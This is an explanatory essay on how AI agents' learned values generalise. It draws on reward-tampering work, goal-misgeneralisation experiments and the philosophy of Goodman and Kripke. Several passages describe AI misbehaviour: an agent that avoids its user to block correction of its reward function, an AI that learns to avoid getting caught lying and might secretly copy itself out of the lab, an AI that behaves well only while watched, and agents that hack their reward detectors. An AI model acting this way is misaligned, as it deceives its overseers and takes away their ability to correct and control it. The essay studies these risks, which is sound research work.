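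His argument protects the smile less well than the button. The button and the wire have always operated together in the agent's experience, so its value function has had no error to correct. The smile and the detector's signal, however, have failed to coincide on ten mornings out of 1,000. Those errors moved weight to the detector even though the robot ran no experiment, provided that a concept of the detector was active at the time. In this model, then, value can move along the causal chain as far as past accidents have separated the links, and nothing moves it further. It also matters how easily an agent can stumble on a shortcut. A robot tidying the kitchen may well pass a smiling cereal box in front of its camera, but it is unlikely to open a wall and short a wire by chance.

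An agent could also come to value the wire through training on imagined cases. Cohen points out that a learning algorithm can use a learned model of the world to predict what would happen in such cases, and train the agent on them as well as on real ones. He says this to explain why evolution is a poor guide, since evolution has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm with a model of the world could train an agent for something equally new before any agent met it. If the model also predicts that a shorted wire brings reward, and the algorithm trains the value function on that prediction, the agent may come to want the shorted wire without ever having tried it. Byrnes's argument therefore works only if the value function learns solely from rewards the agent has actually received.

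### Judging plans by present values

Some researchers have tried to build Byrnes's kind of restraint into an agent on purpose. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski contrasts two designs. A standard reinforcement learner picks the plan it predicts will bring the most reward, so it has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. An *observation-utility agent* contains a component that scores outcomes, and it uses the current version of that component to score the future it predicts, rather than predicting what the component will output later.

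Suppose the robot considers a plan to rewrite its detector so that it always fires. A standard learner predicts a reward at every moment, so it rates the plan highly. An observation-utility robot that values smiles gives the plan no credit, because the predicted future contains no extra smiles. This solves what Demski calls the "easy problem of wireheading". The hard problem arises when the robot evaluates futures by something like human approval, because it may be able to manipulate the human.

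Everitt and colleagues study the same idea formally. They use *reward tampering* for cases where an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, and they separate changes to the reward function from changes to the information it receives. Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t* and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time. A standard agent making a plan at time *k* tries to maximise

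Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

over the later times *t*, so it can gain by changing the settings. A *current-reward-function agent* maximises

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

which scores every future state by the settings at time *k*. Changing the settings later can't raise that score directly.

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, but the reward function starts out reversed. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the reward settings. The agent can also flip the settings itself by stepping on two other squares, one for rocks and one for diamonds.

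| Agent | What it does at its best |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rocks and diamonds to bring reward, then collects both |
| Current reward function, allowing for the effect of new settings on its later choices | Avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, planning as if its settings would never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and collects diamonds |
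| Treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward | Goes to a trustworthy user as soon as it can, then collects diamonds |

So judging plans by present values isn't enough to make an agent accept correction. An agent that foresees its own change of mind protects its mistaken goal, much as a person might take naltrexone to protect a good one. Everitt and colleagues prefer an agent that protects its reward function when accidental damage is the main danger, and one that doesn't when the designers expect to correct the reward function.

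The proofs also depend on conditions that may fail. One is that the reward function's settings must not affect the rest of the world, which an agent might violate by changing its own reward function to persuade others that it will cooperate. Protecting the reward function doesn't stop a robot from holding a drawing up to its camera, because the drawing changes the function's input and not the function. Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate problem with its own remedies.

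None of these designs gives the robot a way to discover that its present values are wrong. If the robot already gives all its weight to the detector, an observation-utility design will preserve that weighting. Demski sees this difficulty even in a system that first builds a model of the world and then learns which situations in the model count as good. In his example, an AI learns to build bridges. If its goal concerned only camera images, it might play itself a video of a bridge being built. Defining the goal in terms of the model avoids this, because the AI can see that the video involves no bridge. But humans labelled the examples, so "the situations that humans labelled as bridge-building when training this system" will fit them at least as well as "building a bridge". More examples can't rule out the first description, because that would take an example that humans both did and didn't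 label as bridge-building.

Cohen and Byrnes reject different premises. Byrnes rejects the idea that a capable agent must treat reward as evidence about its goal. His agent learns about the wire as it learns about anything else, and uses that knowledge to get what it already wants. It places no special value on finding out where the reward comes from, so it has no reason to run Cohen's experiment. In an online discussion of Cohen's argument, one reader made this objection using the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than meditation and still declines them.

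Cohen rejects the idea that a very capable agent could stay committed to one goal when its experience fits several. Suppose an agent has always earned reward by reaching a star on the right of the screen, and the star then appears on the left. He thinks the agent should try whichever goal seems more likely and switch at once if no reward comes. An agent too stubborn to do this would do badly in unfamiliar settings. He also suggests that part of the dispute is verbal. In his terms, a program that wants to win at chess is completely convinced that reward comes from winning. Byrnes's agent, described the same way, starts out finding the distal model far more plausible, which Cohen's third assumption rules out.

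The translation doesn't remove the disagreement, because an agent should revise a conviction about the source of reward in response to evidence but need not revise a value. Which account applies depends on how engineers build the agent. An agent that chooses plans by predicted reward has Cohen's reason to test its camera, but one that chooses them by the learned value of concepts doesn't have that reason until some real or imagined reward changes the value.

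### Not lying, or not getting caught

The same problem arises when designers punish an AI for lying. The AI gets a negative reward when an overseer discovers a lie. The designers want the AI to dislike lying, but a dislike of getting caught fits the record of rewards better. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that this problem affects any reward function that depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, because punishing lying is then the same as punishing getting caught. He expects the AI to end up wanting not to get caught.

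Overseers probably make more mistakes than smile detectors do. If an AI tells 1,000 lies and they catch 900, the hypothesis "lying brings punishment" leaves about 469 bits of surprise, while "getting caught brings punishment" leaves none. The simple value function also shows how the weight on lying changes. Suppose the punishment is −1, the learning rate is again 0.1, and the weights on lying and getting caught both start at −0.5. Each time a lie goes undetected, the AI has predicted too much punishment, so the weight on lying rises towards zero. After 14 undetected lies, with enough punished ones in between, it is about −0.24, and after 100 it is close to zero. If undetected lies are also rewarded, the weight can become positive.

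The AI might learn to avoid lying, as the designers intended, rather than getting caught lying, because "lying" may be a simpler concept and the AI may learn it first, before it knows much about its overseers. But simplicity gives only a fixed advantage, which enough uncaught lies will outweigh. Learning the concept first would give lasting protection, as in the blocking effect, only if lying reliably predicted punishment, and each uncaught lie shows that it doesn't. Byrnes expects the AI to begin with small violations that it could plausibly deny. Because these go unpunished and help it to get what it wants, it learns that breaking rules unseen is generally good. Eventually it might secretly copy itself out of the laboratory, after which punishment would come too late.

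Designers could stop updating the AI's values before this happens. Byrnes calls the process that fits values to rewards *sculpting*, and he thinks that too much of it produces agents that exploit every flaw in the reward function. But he considers switching off all such learning after a set time too crude. The AI's values would then depend on the order of its early experiences, and it would have to apply half-formed concepts to new situations. An AI that had learned to dislike telling outright falsehoods might have no settled attitude to true statements chosen to mislead, and punishment could no longer teach it one.

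## Goodman's "grue": which concept carries over to new cases

An AI whose designers have stopped updating its values must still apply them to situations its rewards did not cover. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past cases do not determine what to predict about new ones, even for something as ordinary as the colour of the next emerald.

### Green and grue

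Goodman picks a future time *t* and calls a thing *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. An emerald that a jeweller finds to be green today is grue and stays grue after *t*, while one that stays in the ground until after *t* is grue only if it is blue.

Let *t* be the start of 2030. Every emerald examined so far was green, so every one was also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same evidence, and each green emerald found before 2030 will fit both too. But they disagree about an emerald first dug up in 2030, which would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. We could replace blue with any other colour, so the same evidence fits any prediction about the colour of later emeralds.

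Goodman answers the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date and "green" doesn't. He introduces a second word, *bleen*, which swaps the colours. A thing is bleen if it is blue and examined before *t*, or green and not examined before *t*. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". For them, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*.

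| Emerald | Our word | The other speaker's word |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before 2030, green | green | grue |
| First examined in 2030, green | green | bleen |
| First examined in 2030, blue | blue | grue |

In the other speaker's language, "green" is the word that has to be defined with a date, and in those terms we are the ones predicting that new emeralds will differ from the old ones.

Goodman calls a word *projectible* if its past cases support predictions about new ones. He thought "green" is projectible because it is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in a great many past predictions, whereas they have used "grue" in practically none. So when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, we should drop the one with the less entrenched word. This rule matches how people choose, but Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of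 Induction* that our history of using "green" may be an arbitrary accident.

Green things look alike to us, and Quine calls this sense of similarity "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection" (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Animals that grouped things usefully were better at finding food and avoiding danger. Quine expected science to replace these inborn groupings with better ones over time.

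This explains why people agree about emeralds, but natural selection has also acted only on cases from before 2030. An ancestor who sorted things into grue and bleen would have eaten the same berries and left just as many descendants. Quine's argument gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity if nature carries on as before, but it doesn't establish what would count as carrying on "as before".

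### A value with a date in it

We can build the same puzzle for values. A *smown* is a facial expression that is either a smile before 2030 or a frown from 2030 on. A *frile* is the reverse. A robot that values smowns will bring Alice coffee every morning through the end of 2029 to make her smile, then start hiding the coffee to make her frown. Until 2030, its reward record is the same as that of a robot that values smiles.

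The weighted sum from earlier sections can't represent this value if its features are a smile (S), a frown (F) and the date being before 2030 (B). It would need

*w*ₛ + *w*ʙ = 1 and *w*ꜰ + *w*ʙ = 0 before 2030,

*w*ₛ = 0 and *w*ꜰ = 1 afterwards.

The two equations for smiles make *w*ʙ equal to 1, and the two for frowns make it −1, so no weights will do.

A more flexible value function could represent "smown", but a preference for simple hypotheses would make it very unlikely. Suppose again that each extra bit in a concept's description halves its starting probability. Describing "smown" takes everything that describing "smile" takes, plus a frown, an instruction to switch and a date. If the frown and the instruction take 15 bits, and picking one day out of the next century takes about 15 more (log₂ 36,525 is 15.2), "smown" starts out over a billion times less probable than "smile". Even the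 versions for every day of the century added together are only about 1/33,000 as probable as "smile". Both concepts predict every reward correctly until the switch, so the rewards before then don't change these odds, and only the preference for simplicity favors "smile".

A robot that is still learning in 2030 would also soon find out that frowns bring no reward. If the switch happens when training ends, the robot never gets that correction. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a hypothetical AI that has an undesired goal and knows that its designers may shut it down if it acts badly. It behaves perfectly during training and differently once it can do so without being shut down. This looks like a grue-like value, but the goal contains no date and never changes. A preference for simple goals offers much less protection here, because the AI needs only one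 steady goal and an accurate belief about who is watching.

### Simple in which language?

The calculation assumed a language with short descriptions of smiles and frowns. In a language whose basic terms are "smown" and "frile", "smown" would be short and the definition of "smile" would have to mention the date. So the appeal to simplicity seems to run into Goodman's symmetry again.

A theorem from the 1960s, due to Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov among others, limits how much the language can matter. Let *K*ₐ(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *x* in programming language A, and *K*ʙ(*x*) the same for language B. If both languages are universal, meaning that they can express any computation, there is a constant *c* such that

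|*K*ₐ(*x*) − *K*ʙ(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*

This is true because putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the shortest program in B that produces *x* gives a program in A that also produces *x*. The interpreter adds the same length whatever *x* is. The same construction works in the other direction, so *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

This is reassuring for someone with a huge amount of varied evidence, because a fixed number of bits eventually stops mattering. But a list of yes/no rewards from 1,000 mornings is only 1,000 bits long. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the theorem allows the choice of language to matter more than everything in the list. And no amount of evidence from before 2030 can help to choose between "smile" and "smown". (David Lewis's natural properties would break the tie, if there are any.)

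A learner doesn't choose its language from all the possible ones, though. The robot's language is its stock of concepts, since a value that matches an existing concept needs only one weight. If the robot had a separate concept for smowns, that concept would be active on the same mornings as "smile", and each would end up with a weight of 0.5. In 2030 the robot would then care equally about making Alice smile and making her frown. But if a world-model forms concepts by predicting its senses, a second variable that always agrees with "smile" wouldn't improve its predictions. This is a practical answer to Goodman rather than a logical one, since it relies on the fact that ordinary learners rarely form contrived concepts like grue.

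The rivals that cause trouble for the robot's designers, "a smile-shaped patch in the image", "any human smiles" and "the detector fires", are short rather than contrived, and each could help a robot predict what it will see next. A preference for simplicity doesn't exclude them and may even favour one of them over the concept the designers wanted, just as "getting caught" may compete with "lying".

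Sometimes the grue-like rule is the right one. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that arranged Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. The rule "Book a restaurant" is simple and fits that record. "Book a restaurant, unless there is a pandemic, in which case arrange a video call" has the same form as "grue", and no case in the record supports the extra clause, but it is what Alice wants. Her wish would also be simple in a language with a short expression for "wherever Alice prefers". Every training record has many features that never varied, such as the absence of a major war, and a learner that ignores them all will avoid smowns but will also keep booking restaurants during a pandemic.

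### Running past the coin

Researchers have tested which simple concept a real learner carries over to new cases by training an agent in situations where two possible goals coincide, then placing it in situations where those goals differ.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

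An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, so its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go right" is at least as simple as "get the coin", so explaining this result doesn't require a strange theory of concepts. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it uses simpler features than the intended one, or when it gives them something to aim for more often. Another of their games shows how the second reason might work. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the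 ratio, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

The CoinRun agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. Varying the coin's position helped because the reward depended on reaching the coin, wherever it was, whereas the reward of Alice's robot depends on the detector.

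Even with a correct reward, varying the training cases didn't always work so quickly. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a small region around the corner, and widened the region step by step. The agents relied on location until the region was quite large, whereas an ideal reasoner would have given up "the reward is in the corner" the first time it failed.

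### One agent, two substitute goals

Langosco and colleagues' agents had a policy, which chose the moves, and a separate critic, which forecast future reward much as a value function does. The critic's forecasts helped to train the policy. The researchers compared these forecasts for 950 images from CoinRun. The forecasts were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether an image showed the coin made no discernible difference.

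They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's score was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The reward was for coins, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right. Designers who had examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. In Byrnes's model the value function selects the plans itself, which makes this kind of mismatch less likely, but an engineer can't assume that every learner is built that way.

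Shah and colleagues report a case of misgeneralisation in an experiment that was not designed to test for it. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles despite repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

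The agent could see its own past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake. It behaved like an agent that has a goal and keeps it, rather than one that treats reward as evidence about its goal. This is weak evidence in the dispute over which of these a capable agent would do, because the partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent had never needed to learn to doubt the partner.

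Something similar can happen without rewards. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before doing a sum. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often asked "What's 6?" first. The ten examples fit both the rule "ask for whatever you don't know" and the rule "ask at least one question".

### Yellow, or bright in one channel

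Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in its way. It seems natural to conclude that the agent had learned "yellow" and not "line".

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this conclusion relies on a human way of describing colours. A digital image stores the brightness of red, green and blue in three separate channels. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. The agent never had to combine the channels into a concept of yellow, because either bright channel was enough to find the line.

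| Object on a black background | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that looks only at the green channel can see the yellow gem but not the red line, so it will appear to prefer yellow. Given a choice between the gem and a green line, it can see both and may go for the line because of its shape. An agent that looks only at the red channel can't see the green line, so it will go for the gem.

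Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on yellow lines in small mazes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents had all learned the same task in the same way, but some seemed to choose by colour and others by shape.

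The channels explain only part of the agents' preferences. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Some agents were also very unusual. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained a handful of agents would probably never see one like it, but might take it to be typical if it happened to be among them.

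### Training on one goal after another

These experiments mostly show that an ambiguous record can lead to the wrong goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Some agents were trained on one goal, and others on one goal and then another. Brown and Young then offered each agent all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, running 100 mazes for each pair. The set included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

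The agents had consistent preferences between new objects, though nothing in the training had required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem had suggested. This happened even though a network can read colour directly from the pixels but has to work out a shape from many pixels together. What counts as simple for a network depends on its design, and other researchers have also found that networks from the family used in this study favour shape.

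Brown and Young's model of these preferences treats them as a matter of similarity. It fits a number to every pair of features, such as red and cross, for how strongly training on one affects the value of the other. The similarity of two objects, sim(*x*, *g*), is the sum of these numbers over each feature of *x* paired with each feature of *g*. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal *g*, the value of another object *x* becomes

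*V*(*x*) = *V*(*g*) × sim(*x*, *g*) / sim(*g*, *g*)

For a red cross, the fitted numbers are 4.5 for red with itself, 8.9 for cross with itself and −0.4 for each pairing of red with cross, so sim(*g*, *g*) is 12.6. A blue cross has a similarity of 7.9 to the red one, so it gets 63 percent of the value. The same calculation gives these results for other objects.

| Training goal | Same shape, different colour | Same colour, different shape |
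|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 63% | Red ring: 25% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 42% | Red ring: 47% |

So even "shape beats colour" is too general, because a cross carries over strongly but a diamond carries over about as well as the colour red. These numbers measure, for a particular kind of network, a counterpart to Quine's inborn sense of similarity. They result from the network's design and training rather than from evolution.

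Earlier training also affected what an agent valued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward in the second stage. An agent that had already learned to value red from an earlier goal came to value it more after training on a red cross, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This resembles the blocking effect, since red already predicted the reward. It also resembles entrenchment, because a feature the agent had used before got the credit for new successes.

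The model used 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 79 or 88 percent of the clear cases, depending on how Brown and Young treated runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version given only the last goal did much worse, but one given both goals without their order did almost as well. Reversing the order of the goals mattered mainly when they shared a feature.

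Brown and Young used one training algorithm, one kind of network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change what an agent prefers, so some of the differences between individual agents may be luck. The averages are more trustworthy because many agents shared each feature.

### Features that people can't see

The channels were easy to understand once someone thought of them, but Buckner argues that networks may also rely on features that people can't perceive. His evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, images altered to fool a network. In a famous case, a change too faint for people to notice made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

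Researchers first thought that such networks relied on meaningless noise in their training pictures. Buckner describes a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that undermined this idea. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new photographs well. When the researchers removed from the training pictures the features that people can't see, the networks became harder to fool but also less accurate. So at least some of these features carried over to new cases, which is what Goodman asks of a projectible feature.

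Quine's evolutionary story therefore shows only that our features were useful enough to our ancestors, not that they are the only good ones. Birds with four kinds of colour receptor can see striking patterns in feathers that look plain and dark to us, and the patterns are real. A network might similarly respond to something real about smiles that no human language has a word for. If so, we can infer little about what the network will carry over to new cases from the fact that people have always found "smile" a natural concept.

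But a feature can be useful for prediction without being a feature of the thing we care about. Buckner compares such a feature to a lens flare in a photograph, which gives reliable information about where the light is but comes partly from the camera. He calls these features *artifacts* and leaves open how many of the networks' invisible features are artifacts. People can still make some sense of the networks' judgements. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone, people who saw nonsensical adversarial images could often guess which labels a machine had given the images.

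Buckner suggests checking whether several networks with different designs all find the same feature, which would make it less likely to be a by-product of one design. He also suggests changing the feature to see whether anything else changes. His example is a forest on his cycling route in Germany, where the flickering light reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer across his vision. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but taking a pill to stop it would not have changed the forest.

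This test matters more for values than for predictions, because a robot that makes plans will change its circumstances itself. If its concept of a smile depends partly on a faint pattern that its camera adds to pictures of smiling faces, the pattern will predict rewards well at breakfast. But the robot may later find that it can produce the pattern without a face. Alice's designers could test the robot with frowns, photographs and cartoons and still miss this, because they would vary only what looks different to them.

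## Kripke's rule-following puzzle: is there a fact about what the learner values?

Suppose the designers overcame this difficulty and knew every weight in the robot's value function and every feature it responds to, including those that people can't see. They could then calculate the score it would give to any plan and predict what the robot would do. A puzzle from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) bears on whether they would also know what it values. The book discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, and Kripke presents the puzzle as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*).

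### Plus and quus

Imagine that you have done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 keeps the example small.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have answered 5, because the function you have always meant by "plus" is *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

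Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If you meant quus by "plus" and want to keep using the word that way, the right answer is 5.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But it isn't contradictory, so some fact about you ought to show that it's false. Having learned a general method, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, doesn't settle the question, because you have counted only finitely many heaps, and the sceptic can say that by "count" you meant something that gives 5 for large ones. A mental picture or a feeling of understanding doesn't settle it either, since it could accompany either function. Addition is simpler, but simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis about the facts to another, and the sceptic is asking whether there is any such fact.

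The sceptic lets you appeal to everything about your past behaviour, your body and your mind. Paul Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, concludes that the puzzle is therefore not about the limits of our knowledge. If someone who knew all the relevant facts still couldn't say what you meant, there would be no fact about what you meant. The same would be true of what you mean now, because tomorrow the sceptic can ask about today's use of "plus".

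Goodman's puzzle about "grue" concerns what will happen, so people who disagree about whether emeralds are green or grue can wait until 2030, dig one up and look. Waiting doesn't settle whether you meant plus or quus, since everyone already agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and 68 quus 57 is 5. If you answer 125, the sceptic can say that you meant quus and made a mistake, or that you have changed what you mean.

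The same goes for a robot that starts making Alice frown in 2030. Everyone will see the change, and the designers may even find a date in its circuits that explains it. They would still have to say whether the date was part of what the robot valued or a fault in how it pursued smiles.

### Reading the answer off the weights

The robot's designers have an obvious reply to the sceptic. The robot's value function returns a number for any pattern of active concepts, including patterns that have never come up. So even if the reward record fits both smiles and smowns, the designers can look up the score for a frown in 2030.

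A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. On the simplest dispositional theory of meaning, a word means whatever the speaker tends to apply it to. The corresponding theory of value is that the robot values whatever its value function would score highly.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. Addition has an answer for every pair of numbers, but most numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die. Nobody is disposed to give the sum of two such numbers, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those pairs.

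A robot can run into this limit much sooner. Suppose it scores each plan by the number of smiles the plan would bring and stores that number in 16 bits. The largest number it can store is 65,535, and one more smile returns the counter to 0. The robot therefore ranks a plan that would bring 65,536 smiles below a plan that would bring one. All its dispositions fit both the description that it values every smile but has a faulty counter and the description that it values smiles on a scale that starts again at 65,536.

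Kripke discusses a similar case, a calculating machine whose gears may slip. We can usually say when such a machine has gone wrong, because its designer meant it to add. The robot's designers can judge the counter this way because they built it, but not the weights, which the robot learned.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that even a glass has infinitely many dispositions. A fragile glass is disposed to break at countless times and places, even near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Boghossian defended this kind of idealisation in 1989 with an example from Jerry Fodor. We know how the volume of an ideal gas would vary with pressure, without knowing everything else that would be true if there were ideal gases. But he also saw that some idealisations go too far. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't mean real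 tortoises can overtake hares. Nobody had a general account of which idealisations are legitimate, and he thought Kripke had to show that the ones for meaning were not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Boghossian had become more pessimistic by 2015. A glass could break near Alpha Centauri without changing in any way, but a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the very largest numbers. That brain might also let them beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't make them a potential world champion now.

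The counter has the same problem. An engineer could give it 32 bits and let it count to 4,294,967,295, or add the bits but keep the restart at 65,536. Which of these is the same robot with more memory depends on what the robot already valued.

### The plastic smile

Many values don't have to cover infinitely many cases. A robot with 20 yes/no features can meet at most about a million combinations, and it is disposed to give each one a score. But it may be disposed to score some of them incorrectly.

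Boghossian gives the example of someone who, on a dark night, would call a horsey-looking cow a "horse". If a word means whatever the speaker would apply it to, this person's "horse" means "horse or cow", and they have made no mistake. On this theory nobody could ever misapply a word, because whatever seems right to the speaker is right. Someone who always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19, would be correctly computing some function other than addition.

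Suppose a version of the robot has no concept of its detector and values only the variable its designers label "smile". Someone leaves a smiling plastic mask in the kitchen. The mask activates the variable from across the dim room, and the robot goes over to it. When the robot touches the mask and finds it hard and cold, the variable switches off and the robot loses interest.

| Circumstances | Does the mask activate "smile"? | If the robot values people's smiles | If it values smile shapes |
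|---|---|---|---|
| Seen across a dim room | Yes | Mistake | Correct |
| After the robot touches it | No | Correct | Mistake |

The designers know both dispositions and can predict what the robot will do. But the dispositions are the same in the last two columns, so they don't determine which response is the mistake.

This matters when someone wants to improve the robot. If it values people's smiles, a camera that can recognise plastic from across the room will help it get what it wants. If it values smile shapes, the engineers should disconnect its touch sensor, because the sensor is misleading it. They can't make the robot better at pursuing its values until they have decided which response to keep.

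### Looking for the right conditions

Favouring the response after touching the mask seems natural, because the robot is better informed by then. A more careful dispositional theory would count only the responses the robot gives in good conditions. It would have to describe those conditions without using notions such as "correct" or "a belief about masks", since the theory is supposed to explain how anything comes to be correct or about masks.

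Boghossian surveys several attempts to specify the right conditions. Fred Dretske proposed those in which the speaker first acquired the word, and others proposed those in which the mind works as it evolved to. Dretske's proposal wouldn't help with the mask, because the robot would also have responded to a mask if it had seen one at breakfast while it was still learning.

Boghossian then argues that no description of good conditions can work, because what someone believes on seeing a thing depends on what else they believe. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. He may think so because he believes that magpies look like this, or that all the birds nearby are magpies, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Endlessly many beliefs could mislead him, and good conditions would have to exclude them all. But to identify which of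 Neil's brain states are those beliefs, we would already need a theory of what his beliefs are about.

The robot's learned concepts have the same problem. It might take the mask for a face even after touching it if it believed that Alice wears a hard prosthesis. It might also ignore a real smile if it believed the kitchen was full of lifelike dummies. The detector is simpler because its designers can specify which images trigger it without mentioning beliefs.

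Jared Warren (2020) offers a more recent proposal, in which conditions are normal as long as nothing, such as drink, exhaustion or strange chemicals in the air, interferes with the speaker's thinking. On his account, someone means addition if, in such conditions, they nearly always give the sum and the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as they work through more problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who reliably gives the sum might mean some function like quus and reliably miscalculate it.

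Warren could fairly answer that this assumes the theory is false, because according to the theory, what people reliably say in normal conditions settles what they mean. The designers could adopt the same rule for the robot. They would then have to accept that the robot valued masks too if it still responded to the mask after a calm inspection, whatever had misled it.

David Lewis applied his idea of natural properties to this puzzle too. In his view, to add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction". One objection is that people usually know what they mean without first working out which function is most natural. This objection has little force for a robot, which may not know what it values. But Lewis's idea doesn't help much with the mask, since people's smiles and smile shapes both seem fairly natural things to value.

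Boghossian concludes that thoughts have content but that we can't define it in other terms. Kripke had called a similar idea "desperate" because it leaves the nature of meaning mysterious. Boghossian replies that Kripke gives no independent reason to reject it. He adds that denying all facts about meaning leads to incoherence. If every statement about what a sentence means were false, no sentence would mean anything, and a sentence that means nothing can't be false.

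This defence of meaning doesn't show that the robot has values in the same sense. Someone could consistently hold that people mean things while robots only have dispositions, but they would need to find a relevant difference between the two, because the sceptic's argument applies to anything that is supposed to have content. And if the robot does have values of this irreducible kind, its designers have no formula for working them out from the weights.

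### Concepts that change

The robot will also meet things it has no concept of yet. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a concept as a fuzzy bundle of associations that changes as the learner learns more. He considers a plan in which designers locate an AI's concept of "human flourishing", give it a very high value by hand, and stop later rewards from outweighing it. He worries mainly about new situations that fit some of the associations and clash with others.

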